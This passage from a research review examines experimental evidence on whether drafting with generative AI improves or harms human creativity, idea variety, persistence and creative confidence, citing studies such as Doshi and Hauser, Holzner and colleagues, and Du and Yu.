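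Still, the result differs from the one for poems, where edited versions scored higher than unedited ones. The poetry program was weak, so almost anyone could improve on its work. GPT-3.5 was already good at thinking of presents for teenagers, and a quick change by someone with no special knowledge of teenagers was about as likely to harm the idea as to help it. As models improve, this will probably become true of more people and more kinds of work. Editing an AI draft instead of writing one would then hurt the finished work less than it hurt the poems, and the editor's changes would also matter less.

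### Settling the idea before the draft

If editors mostly keep a draft's direction, settling that direction beforehand should help. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, tested something close to this. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next, in 105-minute sessions. On the second day, some students let ChatGPT do everything and could only confirm or reject its output. Others came up with the idea and wrote the outline themselves, then let ChatGPT draft and edit, and again could only confirm or reject what it produced. A third group worked with ChatGPT at every stage.

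Students who could only confirm or reject wrote the worst stories, scoring 0.34 points lower on a 1-to-7 scale than students who had made their own outlines and 0.32 points lower than students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. Their stories scored lower mainly because they were less interesting and less coherent, not because they were less original. The restriction lowered scores most among students who had written well on the first day. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story."

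Most writers can do much more when revising than confirm or reject text, so the experiment doesn't show what free editing would have achieved. The comparison with the outliners is more useful, because they had no more control over the sentences than the group that did worst, yet did as well as students who could contribute at every stage. This agrees with Fourie's advice to form one's own account before delegating the language, at least for the quality of a short story. The comparison doesn't show whether the outliners' ideas would have changed if they had written the sentences too.

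Another way to protect the idea is to write the draft and ask the AI only for comments. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* compared this approach with having the AI write the draft, and measured the quality of the resulting advertisements by how many people clicked on them on social media. It found that using an LLM as a "ghostwriter" gave no significant benefit and made experts' advertisements worse, apparently because the experts stayed too close to its text. Using it as a "sounding board" for something they had already written helped non-experts. Clicks measure persuasion more than creativity, but the people clicking did not know they were judging an experiment, so that knowledge could not influence their choices.

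Editing an AI draft, then, mostly helps people recover surface features. They correct facts, replace words they would never use and bring back some of their own style, and they often feel that the text is theirs. They are less likely to recover the idea they would have had, because that usually means abandoning a draft that already works. The writer who asked an LLM for a story about the flat could make the daughter talk like someone she knows and still never wonder about the neighbours. She could also reread the story a week later, find it dull and start again. None of these experiments would have recorded that, since the longest writing session lasted less than two hours.

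## Is the finished work more or less creative?

The editors in McGuire and colleagues' experiment wrote worse poems than people working alone, but they were editing the output of a weak program. Across many experiments, judges have on average rated people's work slightly more creative when they had AI than when they didn't. This result is the best evidence against the view that AI-generated work impairs creativity, if impairing creativity means lowering the quality of what people produce. Some of the same experiments also found that different people's work became more alike when they had AI.

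### Pooling 28 studies

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Their search, up to May 2025, found 691 papers with terms for both AI and creativity in the title. They included only papers that used an established measure of creativity and reported enough statistics to calculate Hedges' *g*. Each paper also had to compare separate groups, either people and AI working alone, or people who had access to AI and people who didn't.

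| Comparison | Studies | *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of people with AI, against people alone | 12 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) |
| Creativity of AI alone, against people alone | 21 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) |
| Variety of ideas among people with AI, against people alone | 4 | −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) |

A gain of 0.27 is small. A random piece from the AI group would be more creative than one from the other group about 58 times in 100. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Based on the spread Holzner and colleagues report, AI would make people's work less creative in roughly three out of ten settings.

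The gain was largest for people without special expertise (0.65), for product ideas (0.74) and for GPT-3.5 (0.59). It was close to zero for academics, for business professionals and, surprisingly, for the stronger GPT-4. These effects are hard to separate because six of the 21 comparisons came from Lee and Chung's experiments, and in all six, ordinary people used GPT-3.5 to think of everyday ideas or products. The larger gains could be due to the model, the people or the task. For creative writing, where Chiang makes his strongest claims, the estimated gain was 0.05, with plausible values from −0.41 to 0.51.

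The near-tie between AI and people is also an average of opposite results. AI did better on the Alternate Uses Task (0.86), and people did better at creative writing (−0.72). Some studies favourable to AI seemed to be missing from the pool, and a standard correction for this moved the overall estimate to 0.36 in AI's favour.

The loss of variety is the largest of the three effects, but it has the least evidence, with only six comparisons from four studies. One of those studies seems to have compared people's stories with stories by 60 LLMs, not with stories by people using an LLM. The estimate shrinks to −0.66 without the most extreme comparison, but it remains significant whichever comparison is left out.

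### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found both effects in one experiment. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, another could get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Those with AI could not change the prompt or paste an idea into the story. They therefore got help with the premise but wrote the sentences themselves, which is closer to the brainstorming Chiang accepts than to the finished output he objects to.

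Six hundred readers rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing who had used AI. Writers who could get one AI idea scored 0.21 points (5.4 percent) higher for novelty than writers without AI, and writers who could get five scored 0.31 points (8.1 percent) higher. For usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story seemed, the gains were 3.7 and 9.0 percent.

Most of the benefit went to people who seemed less creative to begin with. Before writing, everyone had taken a test of divergent thinking by listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Among people with low scores, access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of their stories' novelty by 10.7 percent, usefulness by 11.5 percent, and writing quality by up to 26.6 percent. These gains put them level with the high scorers. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI improved the high scorers' stories,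 which did well with or without it.

The researchers measured each story's similarity to the others in its group as the cosine between its embedding and their average embedding, multiplied by 100. Access to one AI idea raised this figure by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Short adventure stories for teenagers have a lot in common anyway, and the unaided writers' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so AI moved the average story by about a tenth of that range. The stories of writers with AI were also about 5 percent closer to GPT-4's ideas. Having five ideas to choose from did little to restore variety, perhaps because the same prompt produced all of them.

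Stories can get better while becoming more alike because readers judge each one separately, whereas variety depends on how the stories differ. Suppose three people write sea stories alone, about a mutiny, a stowaway and a whale, and readers rate them 3, 4 and 5 for novelty. With AI, all three write about a map that leads to a sunken city, and each story gets a 5. The average rises from 4 to 5, but the number of premises falls from three to one. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and culture to confusion between the novelty of single works and the diversity of a population.

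But novelty depends partly on diversity. A story seems novel only to someone who hasn't read several like it, and Doshi and Hauser's readers each saw at most two stories per topic. If sunken cities turned up in most published sea stories, readers would presumably stop giving those stories 5s. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use AI because it improves her own story, but the more writers use it, the less distinctive their stories become. She also has little chance to notice this because, as *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* points out, current tools don't help users ask whether someone else would have got essentially the same result.

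### When AI adds variety

People often see one another's ideas outside experiments, so Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) let participants do the same in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They recruited 844 volunteers, many through a newsletter for creative professionals, and asked for one creative use for each of five objects, such as a tyre. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. The human examples came from people who had recently done the same task under the same conditions, so ideas passed along chains of 20 answers. Some chains contained only human ideas. In others, the researchers added a few or many ideas from GPT-3.5, which they sometimes labelled as AI-generated.

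Seeing AI ideas made people's answers neither more nor less original, as scored by software. But the answers became more varied when the examples people saw included many AI ideas. Two random answers written after seeing those examples would differ more than two written after seeing only human ideas about 65% of the time. Including only a few AI ideas had little or no effect.

In the human-only chains, answers became more alike over time as people built on the same few ideas. In chains with many AI ideas, this more or less stopped.

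This is the opposite of what Doshi and Hauser found, probably largely because the two studies compared AI users with different groups. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, so they had nothing to converge on. Ashkinaze and colleagues' unaided participants had each read six ideas from other people, and the AI brought in ideas from outside that group. Ashkinaze and colleagues also suggest that merely coming across AI ideas among human ones, as their participants did, may widen the range of people's ideas even if working actively with an LLM narrows it. Holzner and colleagues included this experiment in their comparison of AI with people, but not in their estimate of −0.86 for variety.

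*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Long et al., 2026) describes another experiment in which ideas circulated, run by Shiiku and colleagues with 879 people and GPT-4o. AI-only networks started out creative but lost variety from round to round. Networks that mixed people and AI stayed creative and kept the most variety. Many experiments give participants the same LLM and no contact with one another, and may therefore exaggerate how much variety a whole culture would lose.

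### A human partner or GPT-4o

*Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a preregistered experiment by Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues, randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 people). Partners took turns listing uses for everyday objects and writing a short story.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed Lai and Beaty about the results. People working with GPT-4o produced about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for the human pairs. GPT-4o's ideas were also roughly four times as long (13 words versus three). The human-AI pairs looked more original at first, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

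Human pairs produced more varied ideas than people paired with an AI, and their advantage grew as the work went on. It remained when the researchers counted only the participant's own ideas. That is the most interesting result for defenders of drafting, because it concerns the person's own thinking. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when their partner was an AI. Beaty adds that people draw on their own odd experiences, while an LLM's training makes it fairly predictable.

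Lai compared working with an LLM to working with a human partner, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have done better alone. Lai chose a human partner as the fairer match for an LLM because both contribute ideas in words. But many people who use an LLM have nobody else to work with at that moment, and for them the comparison with working alone matters more.

Human pairs aren't better than AI by every measure. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) reports that pairs of AIs had more novel ideas than pairs of people in all three of its tasks, and that a single AI had more novel ideas than pairs of people in two. This doesn't contradict Lai and colleagues' result on variety, because novel ideas can still resemble one another.

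### Later models

The sameness could be a fault of early LLMs that later ones will correct. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared students' ideas with GPT-4's for products under $50 that college students might buy. Potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's products, which were about seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth. But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. The researchers then collected ideas from later models and measured the variety in a sample of 100 ideas from each (1 minus the average cosine similarity):

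| Source of ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Four models pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.59 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.50 |

Most later models produced more varied ideas than the first GPT-4, but o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers, produced less varied ones. Only the pooled ideas from four models did not differ significantly in variety from the students' ideas. Each model had written its ideas in long lists, where it could avoid repeating itself. When the researchers started a new session with GPT-4o for every idea, variety fell sharply. Separate sessions are closer to how a thousand people would use an LLM, each asking once without seeing the others' results.

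Some of the lost variety may have had little value. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less customers wanted to buy it. Students and GPT-4 came up with equal numbers of ideas that were both novel and appealing.

The stage at which a person contributes may matter as much as which model she uses. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed short stories through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh session of GPT-4 Turbo doing each stage. Readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. The all-human stories were more varied, scoring 0.53 for variety compared with 0.19 for the all-AI stories.

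The researchers then had people do only one kind of task and left the rest to the AI. When a person wrote only the plan, variety rose to 0.36 and creativity ratings stayed close to the AI's. When a person wrote only the draft, following an AI's plan, variety was 0.28, because the AI's later revisions removed much of what the person had added. People who only reviewed made almost no difference to variety (0.21). People who only revised the AI's drafts added the most variety (0.40), but their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the mixed groups, though that difference could be due to chance.

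The result for planning agrees with Hosanagar and Ahn's finding about students who wrote their own outlines. The result for revising is more surprising, since editors in other studies mostly kept the draft's direction. Li and colleagues told their revisers to add their own creativity and didn't allow pasting, which probably encouraged them to write new text instead of making small edits.

In the same experiment, revision didn't significantly raise the average creativity rating of the all-human stories. One story's rating did rise from 3.75 to 5.75, after the next person turned a draft about a young man sleeping on a bench into a story about an AI's first moments of consciousness. The average result is weak evidence against revising one's own work, because each reviser had at most 20 minutes with a stranger's draft. None of them had tried to say something in that draft and been dissatisfied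 with how it came out.

The trials in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* used a more recent model, GPT-5 mini, and let people prompt it however they liked. In one, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. The AI's first drafts were very alike, and many of the story drafts opened with "I woke up." Those first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another, by embedding measures, than the versions people submitted, so people recovered a good deal of variety by editing and asking again. Even so, submissions from people with AI were significantly more alike than those from people without it in 19 of 28 tests. The story writers had all spent up to five minutes planning without AI first, which evidently didn't prevent this.

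The researchers also offered half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures but had no clear effect on the stories. People who kept little of the AI's wording wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone. They may have started with stronger ideas, so this doesn't show that anyone could restore variety just by keeping less. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that variety falls sharply when people simply copy the AI's answers.

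### Good ratings and the person who made the work

AI could stunt creative development even if it improved every story. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the all-AI stories scored three-quarters of a point higher than the all-human ones, but no person developed as a writer by producing them. When a person and an LLM work together, the rating of the finished work doesn't separate their contributions. In Holzner and colleagues' pooled results, AI alone did about as well as people alone, so a person who contributed nothing could still expect an average score.

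It is also unclear whether the writers who gained from AI became more creative themselves. Doshi and Hauser's less creative writers caught up with the others, but the researchers didn't ask them to write a second story without AI, so the writers may have learned what makes a good premise or only borrowed one. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites a study by Fan and colleagues in which learners who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than other learners did, but showed no significant advantage in what they learned or could apply elsewhere.

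The ratings also come from short tasks. Holzner and colleagues note that every study in their field took place at a single point in time. Doshi and Hauser's writers wrote eight sentences, and Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants spent less than two and a half minutes on each idea. Short tasks probably favour AI, because a writer without AI has little chance to discover anything by revising in twenty minutes, whereas an LLM can supply a complete draft almost at once.

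Most of the models studied are also old. Even in trials published in 2026, people worked with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-5 mini, which are much weaker than the best models of December 2026. Stronger models will probably raise the ratings of individual works, especially in fiction, where early models did badly compared with people. They may not make different people's work more varied, since o3-mini came out almost two years after GPT-4 and did worse on variety.

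The effect on a project lasting months is harder to predict. Doshi and Hauser think an AI idea might have less influence on a longer story, because three sentences would guide so little of it. But an early suggestion could also settle a premise that every later chapter depends on. A novelist with a strong model might try more versions of her plot, or she might stop at a good first one. Experiments with eight-sentence stories can't show which is more likely.

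## Do creative ability and confidence weaken with use?

In Fourie's terms, ratings of finished work measure the manuscript but not the author's judgment. Measuring that judgment requires testing people without AI. Defenders of drafting predict that regular AI users will eventually do worse on such tests than similar people who don't use it, or will improve more slowly. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) proposes a strong version of this prediction, that habitual use of generative AI measurably reduces people's ability to come up with ideas. The paper suggests ways to test the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

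AI could erode a skill that a writer already has, or it could only deprive her of the practice she needs to improve. In the first case, her unassisted work should get worse after a period of use. In the second, it may stay the same while people who practise without AI get better. To detect the second harm, researchers need a task at which people improve with practice.

### Five days with ChatGPT

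In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave 61 university students two creative tasks a day for a week. In one, students had three minutes to list creative uses for an object such as a brick. In the other, which had no time limit, they solved a product problem, such as devising new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Thirty-one students could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) on days 2 to 6, while the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked without AI on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when they listed uses for a sponge.

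Raters who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT scored each idea for novelty, and the researchers added up each student's scores, so a longer list could earn a higher total. They also used embeddings to measure how similar the answers in each group were. These were the results for the listing task:

| | Novelty, no ChatGPT | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, no ChatGPT | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
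|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (no AI) | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 6 (ChatGPT for one group) | 14.8 | 39.8 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Day 7 (no AI) | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 (no AI) | unclear | unclear | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The large gain in novelty mostly vanished as soon as the students lost ChatGPT, but their scores did not fall below those of the students who had worked alone. On day 7, the ChatGPT group was still slightly ahead of that group on novelty (*p* = .053) and level with it on usefulness.

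These figures come from the 2024 preprint; the same four researchers later published the work in *Technology in Society* as *Creative scar without generative AI*. The preprint is inconsistent about novelty on day 30. According to its text, the groups did not differ, but one table gives a significant difference in favour of the ChatGPT group (*p* = .038), and another gives nearly equal averages of 2.40 and 2.56. Perhaps those are averages per idea, while the significance test used totals. Either way, the former ChatGPT users did as well or better, so the inconsistency doesn't support the case for harm.

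The study had so few students that it could have missed a moderate loss on some measures. For usefulness on day 7, the results are compatible with the ChatGPT group scoring anywhere from half a standard deviation worse to half a standard deviation better than the students who worked alone. Those students had done five more days of unaided practice, but it gave them no significant advantage. Listing uses for bricks for a few minutes a day apparently didn't teach them much, so the ChatGPT group missed little by not practicing unaided. Five days of drafting a story might have taught them more.

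Liu and colleagues also tested how well students judged their own ideas, an ability close to what Schön called a gyroscope. Students picked the idea they thought was their most creative, and the researchers compared its score with that of the student's highest-scoring idea. On day 7, the former ChatGPT users were about as good at picking their best idea as the other students. This is a modest test of judgment, because choosing the best of several uses for a brick is much easier than seeing what is wrong with a story.

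The similarity between answers is more worrying. On day 30 it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other, a difference the researchers report as significant (*p* ≤ .001). The students had not asked ChatGPT about sponges during the experiment, so they can't have been repeating its answers. They may have picked up a general way of thinking about objects.

The result should be replicated, though. The gap grew from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30, whereas an effect of past use would normally fade. Similarity also depended heavily on the object, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48 among students who never used ChatGPT, so part of the gap might be specific to sponges. Finally, each student's answers are used in many comparisons, since 31 students form 465 pairs. A test that treated each pair as separate evidence would make the result look more certain than it is, and the preprint doesn't explain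 how the researchers dealt with this.

Popular accounts of the study claimed much more than it found. *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, a blog post by birolbaskan, describes a viral claim that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the previous six months may have suffered permanent harm. The students in the study used it for five days, showed no loss in the quality of their ideas, and took their last test a month later. Liu and colleagues encourage some of this exaggeration by writing in their abstract that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run." Their evidence is that students' ideas remained somewhat more alike on one three-minute task.

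### Ideas, strategies and answers

Kumar and colleagues tested far more people for far less time and compared different kinds of help. In their first experiment, 460 people did three rounds of the Alternate Uses Task. One group saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for thinking of uses, and a third had no help. The strategies were based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that prompts people to combine or modify things. Everyone then listed uses for a new object without help.

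People who had seen GPT-4o's ideas were about as original in this last round as people who had received no help (*p* = 1.000). People who had seen its strategies were less original (*p* = .009), though they listed about as many uses. Their ideas were also more alike, both within each person's list and across the group.

In the second experiment, 640 participants worked on word puzzles. Some saw GPT-4o's answer to each of three puzzles. Others got guidance: words associated with each clue, which left them to find the connection themselves. On two later puzzles without help, people who had received guidance were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than people who had never had help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had received the answers did not do significantly worse than those who had never had help (*p* = .682).

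This doesn't fit well with the view that AI does harm by doing people's work for them. Someone who is shown the answer *book* has no reason to look for a word that links *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, while someone who is shown a list of associated words still has to search. If people lose ability by missing practice, those who were given the answers should have done worst.

The people who saw GPT-4o's ideas seem to have ignored many of them and kept thinking of their own. They submitted only about five ideas per round after seeing seven, and their ideas scored nearly half a point lower for originality than GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their results therefore may not show what happens when people hand the task over. This objection doesn't apply to the puzzles. People who saw the answers solved more puzzles while they had help, so many of them must have used the answers, and their later accuracy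 still showed no clear drop.

It's also possible that ready answers and guidance did similar amounts of harm. Kumar and colleagues found that strategies and guidance were worse than no help, but a direct comparison with ready answers showed no significant difference in either experiment (*p* = .126 for originality and .064 for the puzzles).

Participants also had help for only six minutes in the first experiment and three in the second, so they missed hardly any practice. But even a few minutes of help may disrupt what someone does next. A person who has just read three lists of strategies may be tired, or may spend part of her two minutes trying to remember them. Guidance on the puzzles was longer than the answers, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reading may have affected the results. If so, the effect on people who got guidance may have worn off within hours.

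The results are therefore a better reason to doubt that guidance is harmless than to believe that ready answers are safe. They may also help explain the persistent similarity that Liu and colleagues found. People who have learned the same strategy may keep producing similar ideas because they can apply it to any object, whereas a particular idea, such as using pants as a makeshift flag, is of little use when the next object is a bottle. The students in the longer study could ask ChatGPT for whatever they liked, so some may have taken general approaches from it as well as ideas.

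### Giving up sooner

AI could also hold a writer back by making her less willing to persevere, even if it doesn't affect her ability. Murray thought a writer might discover her meaning by staying with a sentence she couldn't finish. A writer who is used to having AI finish such sentences may give up on them sooner.

The best evidence about persistence comes from mathematics and reading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive one. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for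 the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Last three problems | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
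| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that check by copying its answers, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used an unassisted pretest instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was (*p* = .239). In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

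How people used GPT-5 seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the last problems and skipped 13 percent. People who used it for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like people who never had it. Defenders of drafting would expect this result, which is roughly the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found. However, participants chose whether to ask for answers or hints. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people who asked for answers may still have cared less about the task, which would make them more likely to skip problems.

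Lost practice could also account for much of the difference in problems solved. People get better at fractions by doing them, and those without AI had just done eleven or twelve, with the correct solution shown after each mistake. So GPT-5 may have kept people from improving without making anyone worse than before. The skipping is harder to explain this way, although some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed that the sidebar had gone. The last problems came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

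Other experiments on non-creative tasks give mixed results. In the logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. But in a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the benefit of AI carried over to an unassisted exercise straight afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence of harm. They avoid describing this benefit as learning, because the exercise didn't require people to apply the same skills to a new task.

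*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary student writing. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those who had AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Some of that difference may come from the kind of student who chooses to be tutored. The tests measured what students knew about the topic, so they don't show whether students became better or worse at coming up with something to say.

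*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews several experiments of this kind, concludes that they don't by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. The experiments are even less informative about creative skill. Once GPT-5 answers a fraction problem, there is nothing left to solve, but a writer who receives a draft of her story can still do a great deal of work on it. That work is optional, though, and a novel gives her many more opportunities to give up than three fraction problems would.

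### Losing confidence

A writer's belief in her own ability affects whether she attempts an unassisted draft. In McGuire and colleagues' experiment, people who edited a program's poem had lower creative self-efficacy than people who wrote their own. Zhang, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, measured creative self-efficacy before and after a creative task. They taught 58 design students the basics of programming, and the next day gave them three hours to program an interactive poster on the theme of healing. Half could use Wenxiaoyan, an LLM from Baidu, to write code.

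Confidence fell among the students who used AI and stayed about the same among the others. For example, the AI group's average self-rated confidence in solving problems creatively fell from 4.10 to 3.67 out of 5. Experts who didn't know how the students had made their posters also rated the AI group's posters as less creative.

The students had good reason to feel discouraged, because the code often didn't work. One student repeatedly misread what the LLM had produced, asked the instructor for help and generated the code again. Another said "the AI is useless," and two never got a poster to run. Students in the AI group reported much more frustration than the others. Someone who spends three hours with a faulty tool may well end up less confident, whether or not the tool uses AI.

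A current model would produce working code much more often, so students would have less to do and less to be frustrated about. A student might then feel more confident because her poster worked, or less confident because she knew she had contributed little to it. An experiment with a tool that keeps failing can't show which is more likely.

Short creative tests can lower confidence even without AI. Kumar and colleagues asked people before and after each experiment what share of humanity they were more creative than, and the average answer fell in every group, including those without help. In the puzzle experiment, it fell more than twice as much among people who had received guidance as among those without help. If the researchers had tested only people using AI, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of AI.

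Some kinds of AI help may even raise confidence. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), actors used a tool that asked questions about their characters and left all the writing to them, and their confidence in their acting rose. Once they no longer had the tool, they rated their tendency to recall its style of questioning or ask themselves similar questions at an average of 4.87 out of 7. Like the people who learned strategies from GPT-4o, they had picked up a habit from the AI, but they seem to have found this one useful.

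### Does reliance lower confidence, or the other way round?

Students who rely heavily on AI may be less confident because they have missed the experience of writing something good themselves. They may also rely on it because they lacked confidence to begin with. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that heavy users will be less confident.

*Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* (Du and Yu, 2026) surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature up to four times between February and November 2025. The students rated statements about their reliance on AI, such as "I rely on AI tools to generate ideas for my literary writing assignments." They also rated their confidence in their creative writing, including their ability to write an original short story that expressed their own voice.

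Du and Yu compared each student with herself, using a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. Suppose a student's confidence is usually about 3.5 out of 5 and falls to 2.8 in April, after a discouraging class. The model estimates whether students in her position tend to rely on AI more than usual at the next survey, in September. It also estimates whether students who have been relying on AI more than usual tend to be less confident than usual at the next survey. A student who is always timid and always uses a lot of AI doesn't affect either estimate, because she hasn't changed.

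When a student's confidence was one standard deviation below her usual level, her reliance at the next survey tended to be a little over a quarter of a standard deviation above its usual level (β = −.276, *p* < .001). This held both within a semester and over the summer break. Higher reliance was also followed by lower confidence, but this link was much smaller and could be due to chance (β = −.085, *p* = .072).

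Du and Yu's study does not rule out that relying on AI harms confidence. They calculated that if the true effect were as large as their estimate, a study of this size would have detected it only 53 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance would have required about 700 students. Among the 298 students who completed all four surveys, the effect was slightly larger and was statistically significant (β = −.100, *p* = .037). Based on the standard error, the true effect for the whole sample could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to −.18, twice the estimate.

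The method could also miss harm that had already happened. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by the first survey, so if a student had already lost confidence by relying on it, the model would count her lower confidence as her usual level. Students who generally relied on AI more tended to have lower usual confidence (*r* = −.342), but this correlation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it wouldn't show whether the reliance or the low confidence came first.

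Average confidence stayed between 3.21 and 3.23 out of 5 during the study, and average reliance stayed just below 3. AI use could still have held back the students' confidence. They were studying literature, and many were taking creative writing courses, so they might otherwise have become more confident over most of a year. Without a comparable group that didn't use AI, we can't tell whether they would have.

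The two effects could also reinforce each other, as students who doubt their ability turn to AI, get less practice and doubt themselves more. If both estimates are right, this cycle is weak over the period of the study. A drop of one standard deviation in confidence would raise reliance by 0.28 at the next survey, which would then lower confidence by only about 0.02 at the following one. The cycle could still matter over several years, or for students who have AI do most of their writing.

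Du and Yu's method controls for stable differences between students, but not for things that change over time. A harsh grade could both lower a student's confidence and lead her to use AI for the next assignment, even if her confidence played no part in that decision. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about studies in which heavy users are less confident or less able, because some of them were probably struggling before they turned to AI.

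### Work that feels less like one's own

People may also write less, or less willingly, if AI takes away some of what they enjoyed about writing. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in Britain and the United States, all of whom used AI at least twice a week, to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. These were most often pieces of writing or visual art.

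In all three of the researchers' studies, people remembered feeling less authentic when they worked with AI. In the British study, authenticity averaged 6.21 out of 7 for work made alone and 4.97 for work made with AI. People also thought they had put less love into the AI-assisted work (3.92 compared with 5.60) and rated it as less creative (4.48 compared with 5.36). They reported more guilt and shame about it, but both averaged below 2 out of 7.

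AI may not have caused these differences. The researchers randomised the order in which people recalled the two works, but the participants had already decided for themselves which work to make with AI. Someone might use AI for a birthday invitation but write a poem for her mother herself, and then remember more love in the poem because she cared more about it from the start. The kinds of work also differed. In the British study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or do-it-yourself project as the work they had made alone, and only 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work. Someone who knits a jumper for a friend will probably remember it fondly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

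The researchers also tried to test whether love for a work makes it feel authentic. They asked some people to think about the parts of their unaided work they had felt passionate about, and others to think about the parts they hadn't. These instructions changed neither how much love people saw in the work nor how authentic they had felt. Love and authenticity are correlated in people's memories, and Carson and colleagues estimate that differences in love statistically account for about half of the difference in authenticity. But the correlation may arise because people who remember a work warmly rate it highly on both.

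The result for motivation is especially hard to interpret. People remembered being less intrinsically motivated, or less driven by things like learning and self-expression, when they made the AI-assisted work. In the British study, motivation averaged 4.21 for that work and 4.81 for the other work. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much effort people said each work had taken. Perhaps AI made the work easier, so people became less involved. Or perhaps they had little interest in the work, so they put in little effort and let AI do more.

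Memories like these can show that people who use AI regularly tend to place more value on the work they make without it, but not whether using AI left anyone less inclined to write the next poem herself. To test that, researchers have to assign people to work with or without AI and then measure their motivation afterwards. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) that measured motivation over time. In it, people who used AI afterwards lost more intrinsic motivation and became more bored than people who relied on their own effort. That boredom may pass within a week, but if it returns whenever a writer works without AI, she will eventually stop working that way.

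## Can tools and working methods keep people developing their own ideas?

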